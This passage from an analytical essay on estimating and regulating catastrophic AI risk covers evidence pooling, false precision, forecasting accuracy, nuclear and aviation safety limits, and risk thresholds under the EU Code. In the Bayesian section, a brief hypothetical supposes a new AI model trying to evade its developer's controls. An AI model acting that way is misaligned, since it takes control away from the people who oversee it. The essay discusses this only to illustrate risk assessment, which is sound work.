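| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
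| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict between experts and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Both assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts mostly rely on the same evidence, so logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average, is usually better. Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming, and concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

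### Why a decision still needs odds

A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of confidence, would object that people have to act. Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. The second triplet gives reason both to refuse it, because Belief is only 0.1%, and to take it, because Plausibility is 99.7%. The regulator must still choose, and either choice amounts to a bet on whether the chance is above 1%.

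Someone who used Belief as betting odds would also miss guaranteed profits. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the die shows a star and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who never pays more than their Belief would give at most 17 cents for the first and 33 cents for the second. If the tickets were offered separately at 30 and 40 cents, they would turn both down, although buying both guarantees a profit of 30 cents.

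Bayesians can express ignorance too, with a distribution over the probability. Suppose two analysts both put the chance that a new AI model will try to evade its developer's controls at 25%. The first bases this on the equivalent of 100 earlier models, and the second on the equivalent of one. If the new model does try to evade control, the first analyst's estimate for the next model rises to 26% and the second's to 63%. Both would have placed the same bet before the test, but only the second had much to gain from waiting for the result. *A Model-based Approach* likewise says that the spread of the distribution shows how far new information could move an estimate, and that a decision-maker can still reduce the distribution to its mean.

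This answers the objection that probability can't represent ignorance, but the number may still be arbitrary. If the ticket on a star cost 38 cents, someone who put the probability at 33% would refuse it and someone who split the ignorance equally would buy it, though both know the same things about the die. Lohn similarly objects that distributions impose a structure the evidence rarely justifies.

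The two positions are compatible in practice, because Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. Policymakers need the probability to make a decision, and the other two answers show how much that decision rests on a guess.

It also helps to work out the break-even probability, above which a precaution is worthwhile, before asking anyone for a forecast. If it is 0.05%, the precaution is justified by both the median sceptic's forecast of 0.12% and the median concerned participant's forecast of 20%. One sceptic in the study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. If the break-even probability is 5%, the two median forecasts lead to different decisions, and a regulator would have to find better evidence, decide whom to trust, or fall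 back on tiers of safeguards tied to scenarios instead of probabilities.

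## When is a number falsely precise, and how can it be tested?

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. Suppose the analysts who ran the extortion simulation report an expected loss of $18,734,212 a year (as before, the figures for this case are invented). Their report could be falsely precise because the loss figure has too many digits, because the range around it is too narrow, or because the model leaves out an important path to harm.

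Extra digits are the easiest fault to spot and the least harmful. In that simulation, 90% of the draws fell between about $3 million and $50 million, so a reader learns as much from "about $20 million" as from a figure with more digits.

A range that is too narrow is harder to notice. Suppose an expert gives a 90% range of 0.1% to 1% for one step of an attack, but their 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a calibrated 90% range would span a factor of about 275 instead of ten. Combining steps makes the error larger. For three independent steps with tenfold ranges, a simulation would give a 54-fold range for the product, whereas calibrated ranges would give a range of about 17,000-fold.

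A missing path is the hardest to detect, because nothing in the output shows that it is missing. The extortion simulation put the chance of a $10 billion loss at zero until someone thought of an attack through a shared software supplier. Analysts can allow for missing paths by adding a "leak" term, the probability of success by some route not in the model. In the earlier example, where phishing and a software flaw together gave criminals a 44% chance of getting in, a 10% leak would raise it to 50%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that leaks matter but set them to zero for simplicity, which is also a guess and probably a worse one than a nonzero estimate would have been.

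Simulation helps with the first two faults by showing how wide the range of the total is, but only if the experts' ranges reflect their actual uncertainty. It also can't account for paths that were left out of the model.

Making a model more detailed doesn't prevent false precision. At the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues, participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models, which can look more accurate while depending heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Participants also suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

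Omissions matter most when the estimate is tiny. Suppose a model puts the annual chance of a disaster at one in a million, and there is a 2% chance that it omits a path to that disaster with an annual probability of one in 1,000. The possible missing path adds 0.02 × 0.001, or one in 50,000, which is 20 times the model's own figure. Nearly all of the combined estimate then depends on the 2%, which has to come from outside the model.

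### The case against numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good forecasts. Car insurers, for example, have accident records for similar drivers, and astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can only guess at the chance of AI extinction because there are no similar past events and no reliable theory.

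Estimates of extinction risk from AI differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

They also argue that a good forecasting record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never reports less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, an evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion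 under another.

These huge numbers depend on how the test is set up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule, because luck would affect both scores in the same way. If the questions were also limited to events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Larger exaggerations can be detected with even fewer. If someone gave a 1% chance to events that really happen one time in a million, their forecasts would look doubtful after about 300 with no event. So exaggeration can be detected only where there are hundreds of comparable rare events to forecast, and there are none for AI extinction.

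Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that experts turn vague fears into figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate as techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts. Such figures add authority but no evidence. This matters when a government uses them to restrict what people may do, because those people deserve a justification they can examine.

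This is a strong case against using a bare probability of extinction to set policy, but a much weaker one against the rest of a risk model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions, and they favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects. Their objections hardly apply to estimating the chance that criminals get into a company's network, because there are plenty of past cases.

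### What words hide

A government that ignores the numbers still has to judge how likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In saying so, they compare the risk with and without restrictions but give no number for either. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident in that comparison if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

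Words can hide an existing numerical estimate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. The 30% figure may have been a poor estimate, but it would have been harder to misread.

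Predictions in words are also harder to prove wrong than predictions in numbers. If a model predicts that AI will increase cybercrime losses tenfold and they don't rise, Murray and colleagues would treat that as a reason to review the model. Someone who predicted that losses would rise "significantly" could defend the prediction after almost any outcome. Numbers have this advantage mainly for the steps before a catastrophe, where outcomes come soon enough to check the predictions.

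### What forecasters lose by rounding

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in a numerical forecast is informative. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. If forecasters couldn't tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, rounding their forecasts shouldn't make them less accurate, and might make them more accurate by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

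The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. They divided the probability scale into two, three or seven bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and calculated how much worse the score became. Two bands match phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three match low, medium and high confidence, and seven match the probability terms US intelligence agencies use.

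| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bands, official US ranges | 0.7% worse | 0.5% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 0.5% worse | 40% worse |
| Three equal bands | 12% worse | 5.9% worse | 236% worse |
| Two equal bands | 31% worse | 15% worse | 562% worse |

These figures are averages over the questions, and the medians are mostly smaller but show a similar pattern. Rounding to two or three bands clearly discards information, even for untrained people. With seven bands, most people lose very little, so the study is weaker evidence against a good verbal scale than against "low, medium, high".

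The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. Suppose one of them gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen. Rounding to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, about 7%, raises the score from 0.0004 to 0.005, which is nearly 13 times as bad but still good. Rounding to the official US scale loses less accuracy because its lowest band is narrower. This supports using narrower bands near zero, as scales based on factors of ten do.

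After Friedman and colleagues accounted for overall accuracy, education and numeracy predicted almost none of the variation in people's ability to make fine distinctions. People who had received an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could use more bands without losing accuracy, and a company could provide both the training and the teams.

### Does this carry over to rare events?

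The study provides little evidence about estimates of catastrophic risk. When the researchers divided the probability scale into seven equal bands, the lowest ran from 0 to 14%. Forecasters also answered in whole percentages, so the results can't show whether anyone can tell a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. On average, they answered 76 days before a question closed, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe often cover years or decades.

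Within that lowest band, rounding made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. For all forecasters together, it made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved both, apparently because many ordinary forecasters had been too sure that unlikely events wouldn't happen. Friedman told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs an early-warning project on mass killings, that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events, but in the published results this is clearly true only of superforecasters.

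The Brier score is also a poor measure of how much rounding matters when the harm is very large. Rounding a 0.1% chance to 7% adds only about 0.005 to the expected score, but it multiplies the expected loss by about 70. Rounding rare risks into a wide band can therefore lead to a bad decision while barely changing a forecaster's record. This is a good reason to use numbers for rare events, but it doesn't show that people can supply accurate ones.

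### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when no commercial reactor in the United States had melted down. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one meltdown every 200 years across 100 reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government adviser had asked beforehand whether anyone should dare attempt such a study before knowing how to do it. When the study came out, critics attacked its incomplete data, faulty calculations and misleading comparisons with other risks.

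The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. But according to the NRC's summary, they thought the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds, meaning that its range was too narrow. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had nonetheless praised the method.

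The reviewers also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms, and that the report was so unclear that outside experts struggled to follow it. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that peer review had been inadequate. It also said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, in a passage quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group.

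Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. The accident supported the study's earlier conclusion that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators.

The accident is evidence that the true meltdown rate was higher than the study's one in 20,000 per reactor-year, though a single event can't settle the question. American reactors had by then run for a total of several hundred years. Over 500 reactor-years, the study's rate would give a 2.5% chance of at least one meltdown, while a rate ten times higher would give 22%. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* had reached the opposite conclusion, that the study's average was most likely 12 times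 too high, but it agreed that the error bars were much too small, by a factor of 13. The accident provided little evidence about the chance of a large release of radioactivity, because the containment building held most of it in.

The NRC kept the method but used it differently. It set up a formal peer review committee in 1989, when it published a draft of a successor study. Today it combines calculated probabilities with engineers' judgement. Modellers of AI risk can hope for a similar result, using an early model to find the dangerous paths before anyone trusts its total risk estimate. But their task is harder, because the reactor analysts had failure records for many of the parts.

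### Testing the parts that happen often

In mature fields, modellers check a risk model against what happened, as insurers do with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers of AI catastrophe can't do this, and that waiting until they can would defeat the purpose of modelling it. The workshop's participants found no complete substitute for this check, but some parts of a model can be tested now.

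One way to test an estimate is to predict the results of experiments before they are known. Murray and colleagues hope to do this for studies of how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. Such a test could quickly settle some disagreements, like the one in the Cybench pilot, where the two groups estimated 72% and 38% for the hardest task. If those were the only two possibilities, about 30 independent attempts to deploy malware in a realistic test network would be enough to tell which was right, with less than a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. The modellers would have to record their prediction first, because results they have already used to adjust the model can't also test it.

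Crime statistics could provide another test. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every BountyBench task, and Murray and colleagues think security companies would be able to detect it. But AI models, defences and criminals' habits all change at the same time, so a rise might have causes other than AI, and the lack of one might mean that better defences had cancelled out AI's effect.

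In backtesting, analysts give a model only the information available at some past date and compare its output with what happened next. This is a good test of whether the model's ranges are too narrow. If it gives 90% ranges for losses in each of 20 past quarters, about 18 of the actual losses should fall inside them. If only 12 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because the chance of 12 or fewer would be below 1 in 1,000 if the ranges were accurate and the results independent.

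The records are often too poor for this test. Workshop participants said that sources can differ widely on how much damage an attack caused, and databases of software flaws usually don't show whether an attacker used AI. A model can also pass the test while leaving out a catastrophe too rare to appear in the records, such as the attack through a shared supplier.

A model deserves less trust if it fails to predict small harms, but predicting them well doesn't show that it is right about extinction. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

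### Changing the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs change, and it doesn't require a record of past disasters. If varying an input over its whole plausible range barely changes the result, an error in that input doesn't matter much. Analysts should next study the inputs that change the result most. In Gomez's simulation of loss of control, this test would have shown that the result depended mainly on the steepness of a curve that nobody had measured.

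Analysts often change one input at a time, which can understate how wrong an estimate might be. If three factors might each be three times too low, tripling them one at a time raises the estimate only threefold, but tripling all three together raises it 27-fold. Such joint errors are likely if the inputs depend on one another, for example because the same AI model helps with every step. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. They also warn that a risk model can be stable under all these changes and still misrepresent the world.

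Comparing separately built models tests their structure as well as their inputs. Participants at the workshop increasingly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. An estimate is more credible when models with different assumptions give similar answers, and when they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters most. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted better. Modellers of AI catastrophe can't set such weights yet because they have no outcomes to compare their predictions with.

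Rival models can be useful even when their totals differ. Suppose one model estimates annual extortion losses at $20 million and another at $90 million, but both show that better backups would prevent more of the loss than staff training. A company that can afford only one of these measures can choose backups without deciding which total is right. This ranking doesn't show whether backups are worth their cost, though. If they would prevent a tenth of the losses and cost $5 million a year, they would be worth buying under the second model ($9 million saved) but not under the first ($2 million saved).

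Rival models can also contain the same mistake. Two teams that use the same experts and the same list of scenarios will probably miss the same path to catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Testing the reviewers

When outcomes can't correct a model, much depends on the people who check it. Murray and colleagues' test with planted errors, mentioned earlier, checked this directly. Here are the three probabilities that they falsified, all from a ransomware scenario:

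| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's comment, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collect files | 90% | 25% | Not a serious obstacle for attackers |

Two of the reviewer's three objections were mild. The researchers had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, which reviewers don't normally expect. Catching all three errors is also weak evidence, because someone who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch all three 5% of the time.

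A better test would use more reviewers and more errors, give no warning about the particular scenario, and count objections to genuine estimates, since otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Errors in individual steps are also worth planting because they can be hard to notice in the total. The three original probabilities multiply to 32% and the falsified ones to 19%, a difference that someone looking only at the final loss could easily miss.

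Planted errors of this kind test whether reviewers notice wrong numbers, but a missing path is often the more serious fault. Researchers could test whether reviewers notice missing paths by deleting a known one from the model, such as the attack through a software supplier, and seeing whether anyone asks about it. A reviewer who misses the deletion is unlikely to find the paths that the modellers forgot.

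### How to report an estimate

An estimate should let readers see which of these faults it might have. Five rules cover most of what they need:

1. Round the figure to match the range. If the range spans a factor of ten or more, one significant digit is usually enough.
2. Give the range and its confidence level, and specify whether it describes the average year or the losses in an actual year.
3. For each important input, specify whether it comes from records, an experiment, expert judgement or an assumption. Where the evidence is very thin, measures such as Lohn's Belief and Plausibility can show how little there is.
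4. List the known omissions and whether they probably make the estimate too high or too low. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to establish whether a result is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.
5. Name the evidence that would change the estimate. Workshop participants generally preferred to update models when something important changed, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, instead of relying only on a fixed schedule.

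Here is how the analysts in the invented case might rewrite their $18,734,212:

> We expect AI-assisted extortion to cost the companies in this study about $20 million in an average year (90% range: $3 million to $50 million). The number of attempts comes from police and insurance records. The chances of success and the loss per attack come from one expert, whose ranges we have not tested. We left out attacks through shared software suppliers, which could cost $10 billion at once, so our estimate is probably too low. We will revise it if a new AI model helps testers reach protected files in more than half of their attempts.

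## How should a risk threshold be applied to an uncertain estimate?

Some regulators set a risk threshold in advance. The threshold is a level of likelihood and severity above which they won't accept an activity. A single number is easy to compare with a threshold, but estimates of catastrophic AI risk often range from far below any plausible threshold to far above it. The decision can then depend on which figure from the range the regulator uses.

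### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the example of aviation, where a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to each kind of failure, such as losing all flight controls, not to the aircraft as a whole. European certification guidance derives the limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted such faults to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours in new designs. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided this limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

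Engineers calculate such a figure from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts, which they get from tests and maintenance records. They can't check it by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. If three independent systems each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and any one of them can keep the aircraft flying, the chance of losing all three in that hour is one in a billion. Engineers can also search the design for anything that would make the three fail together, such as a shared power supply.

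For reactors, the NRC uses a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which is long enough for a rough check. At the benchmark rate, about two cores would have melted, but at least five have, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This doesn't show that American plants miss the benchmark, because most of the world's reactors are outside the NRC's authority and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. But an estimate made one reactor at a time can be wrong when a single event can damage several reactors, as it did there.

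Aviation and nuclear power don't rely on probabilities alone. As Touzet and colleagues describe, a design must also pass fixed tests, however unlikely the failure being tested. An airliner has to be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and a reactor's safety systems have to cope with a major coolant pipe break. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilities as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. It requires facts that inspectors can check, such as the measured strength of a hull.

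AI developers have no comparable records. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this as one reason why risk thresholds are much harder to set for AI. Touzet and colleagues want fixed tests for the most severe AI risks too, but concede that today's models can't provide the proof such tests would need.

### One limit, three verdicts

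Suppose, in an invented case, that a regulator accepts at most one AI-caused disaster of a certain size in 10,000 years. Analysts estimate the rate for a new model. Their median is one in 100,000 years, and their 90% range runs from one in 10 million to one in 1,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm is

σ = ln(100) / 1.645 = 2.8

The limit is ten times the median, which is ln(10) / 2.8 = 0.82 standard deviations above it on a log scale, so the true rate has about a 21% chance of exceeding the limit. The mean is e^(σ²/2), or about 50, times the median.

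| Figure compared with the limit | Value | Size relative to the limit | Verdict | Median needed to pass with the same spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 years | One-tenth | Pass | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Mean | 1 in 2,000 years | 5 times | Fail | 1 in 500,000 years |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 years | 10 times | Fail | 1 in 1 million years |

If a regulator sets a limit without specifying which figure to compare with it, the strictness of the rule can therefore vary by a factor of up to 100.

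The median is the hardest to defend because it would stay at one in 100,000 even if the analysts raised the top of their range from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The mean takes the whole range into account and, as with Carlsmith's chain of claims, is the right figure for the overall chance of a disaster. The NRC also starts with the mean when it compares a plant's estimated risk with its guidelines.

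But the mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution that the analysts know least about. In the invented case, about 88% of the mean comes from rates above one in 1,000, beyond the top of their 90% range. The analysts never described that region, so its shape comes from the lognormal curve. If they could rule out rates above one in 100, the mean would fall to about one in 5,300 years, still nearly twice the limit. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 would lower it to about one in 15,000 years, and the model would pass.

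Comparing the limit with the 95th percentile means accepting the model only if the analysts are 95% sure that it meets the limit. This rule is less sensitive to the far tail than using the mean, and it is usually the most cautious of the three. But when a lognormal 90% range spans a factor of more than about 50,000, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, so a model could pass the 95th-percentile test and fail the test based on the mean.

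When an estimate is this uncertain, a regulator needs an option between accepting and refusing a model. It could accept the model when the mean and the 95th percentile are both below the limit, refuse it when even the median is above, and otherwise allow a restricted release while the developer collects evidence. The model in the invented case would get a restricted release. If new evidence left the median unchanged but narrowed the range to between one in a million and one in 10,000, the mean would fall to one in 38,000 and the 95th percentile would fall to the limit. The evidence might instead show that the true rate was above the limit, which had a 21% probability under the original estimate. That is a good reason to collect the evidence before a full release.

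Britain's nuclear regulator already uses two risk levels. It expects new plants to limit accidents that would kill 100 or more people to no more than one in 100,000 years, and its inspectors stop asking for improvements when the frequency is below one in 10 million years. Between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

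Whichever rule a regulator chooses, the regulator should apply caution only once, when comparing the overall estimate with the threshold. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and the upper bound for each is three times its median. An analyst who uses the upper bound at every step will get 3⁵, or 243, times the result from using the medians, although the 95th percentile of the product is only about 12 times its median. A model could then fail the threshold because of how the analyst combined the steps.

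### Estimates that cover only part of the risk

These comparisons assume that the estimate covers the whole risk, but many current methods probably give only a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that a lower bound may be good enough for choosing between precautions, but that enforcing a threshold may require an upper bound. If a partial estimate already exceeds the threshold, the model fails, since adding the missing scenarios would only increase the risk, but a partial estimate below the threshold isn't enough to conclude that the model passes.

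The limit also has to specify whose risk it covers. If 20 developers each release a model that just meets a limit of one disaster in 10,000 years, and the risks add up, society faces about one disaster every 500 years. Aviation regulators dealt with the same problem when they divided their target among 100 kinds of failure. An AI regulator would have to divide a total limit among a changing number of companies, and decide what happens to everyone's share when a new one arrives.

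### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

A risk threshold might state, for example, that an AI system must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

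In the invented extortion case from earlier, criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and one success in 1,000 spreads into a billion-dollar disaster, so the annual chance of a disaster is about 0.5%. If a risk threshold allows AI to add 0.1 percentage points to that chance, the success rate can rise to at most 6%. It would reach 6% if the criminals' chance of reaching the files rose from 25% to 30%. The developer can ask experts which test result would imply a 30% chance and set its capability threshold at that result.

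The least certain number in the calculation still affects the answer. If one in 300 successes spread instead of one in 1,000, the same limit would allow the chance of reaching the files to rise only to 26.5%. If a model led criminals to make 120 attempts instead of 100, the risk would reach the limit even if they became no more skilled. A capability threshold derived this way is therefore as uncertain as the risk model behind it, although it looks more certain.

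The approach still has the practical advantage that the developer makes the uncertain calculation before it knows which model will be affected, when it has less reason to want a particular answer. But it has to repeat the calculation whenever attackers or defences change, or the capability threshold will no longer match the risk it was meant to limit. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to inform decisions more directly if estimates become more reliable.

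### Tiers that fall back from numbers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at the University of Oxford, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and assigning precautions to each tier in advance. In its example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable.

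One proposal is to define risk tiers with numbers where the risk can be quantified. Under this proposal, cyberattacks are a good candidate because there are records of past attacks and because AI will probably cause minor harms there before major ones. Where the numbers would have unacceptably large error bars, scenarios would define the tiers instead. The top tier would be a harmful scenario that has fully occurred, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. If even that is impossible, the tiers would be based on capabilities.

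This order lets a regulator start before every risk has a good estimate. But the memo doesn't specify how wide an error bar has to be before the regulator should use scenarios instead of numbers. The 90% range in the invented case spans a factor of 10,000, and a developer whose model was about to fail the numerical test because of its mean estimate could argue that this range was too wide for the test to apply. A regulator could remove the incentive to argue this by making the scenario test at least as strict as the numerical one.

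Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers to keep borderline systems from slipping into a lower tier. The buffers would be larger where measurement error is larger and in the more dangerous tiers. This is close to the rule based on the 95th percentile. In the invented case, requiring that percentile to meet the limit is the same as requiring the median to be at most one hundredth of the limit.

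Developers would classify a system several times, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release, because a new way around its safeguards could move it into a higher tier. To return it to a lower tier, developers could choose the cheapest sufficient precautions, or a regulator could prescribe which ones to use. The memo suggests that some precautions, such as securing a model against theft, might be worth requiring regardless of cost. Such requirements would resemble aviation's fixed tests, which apply even when the probability is in dispute.

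### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

The Berkeley proposal by Jackson and colleagues concerns cyberattacks, where developers' thresholds are mostly yes-or-no limits on ability, though a few contain numbers. The AI company Magic includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed the figure.

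Jackson and colleagues would connect such abilities to attackers and defences in a Bayesian network. In their phishing example, whether an employee opens a malicious email depends partly on how well AI writes and how well email filters work. A study they cite shows why a threshold should account for both attack and defence. Automated AI phishing got 54% of recipients to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. But the same study found that an AI model could detect about 97% of phishing emails without false alarms. If everyone had such a filter, and the emails it missed were no more convincing than the rest, fewer than 2% of the emails sent would get a click. The click rate alone would suggest that phishing had become more than four times as dangerous.

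Developers could also run the network backwards to find which combinations of changes would take the risk over the limit, then set earlier warning levels for those variables. So far the network is only a sketch. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities it needs, and they don't propose a limit. If a finished network gave an 8% probability that the risk was in its "intolerable" state, someone would still have to decide whether 8% was enough to delay a release.

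### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) brings risk estimation and acceptance into a regulatory scheme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

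Developers who sign the chapter have to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that these estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's own examples include a rating such as "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, so a developer can meet the requirement with ordinal ratings, which can't be multiplied or added.

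Under the Code, developers decide whether a risk is acceptable by defining measurable tiers based on what a model can do, which may also include risk estimates. They must apply a safety margin that allows for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail, and they may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code sets no numerical limit and no size for the margin. In the invented case, a developer could use the mean to defend a margin of 50 or the 95th percentile to defend a margin of 100. A model whose median was one in 700,000 years would pass with a margin of 50 but fail with a margin of 100.

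Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines since August 2, 2026. How much it can demand depends partly on the Code's requirement for "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define these methods, and the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop didn't agree on what they are. As of late 2026, the Code allows a rating like "unlikely", but a regulator could still object to the method behind it. That objection will get stronger if numerical risk models become standard practice, even if the Code doesn't change.

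### Who sets the limit, and who makes the estimate

Companies currently set most of these limits themselves. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set them, and Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to decide how much risk society accepts. The argument against leaving the decision to companies is strongest for catastrophic risks, because most of the people who would be harmed have no say in whether a model is released. Jackson and colleagues add in the Berkeley paper that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards when one group controls a risk and another bears it.

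Developers know their models best, so they will probably still make many of the estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that they have an incentive to make them low. They wouldn't need to falsify any data. The model in the invented case fails on its mean of one in 2,000 years, but any of these choices would let it pass:

- Narrow the 90% range from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100, which lowers the mean to one in 38,000.
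- Cut the distribution off at one in 1,000 because anything higher seems implausible.
- Divide the disaster into ten equally likely scenarios and compare each with the limit separately, at one in 20,000.

A developer could also commission several estimates and submit the lowest. If honest estimates of the same risk typically differ from the middle one by a factor of ten, the lowest of five will be about 15 times too low on average.

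A regulator can prevent much of this by fixing the rules before it sees a result. It would specify which scenarios belong together, which figure it will compare with the limit, and how the analysts must treat the tail. It would also require them to submit every estimate they commissioned. The workshop participants also thought that an organisation that provides services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst for the most capable systems, and doubt that auditors and government rules can remove it entirely.

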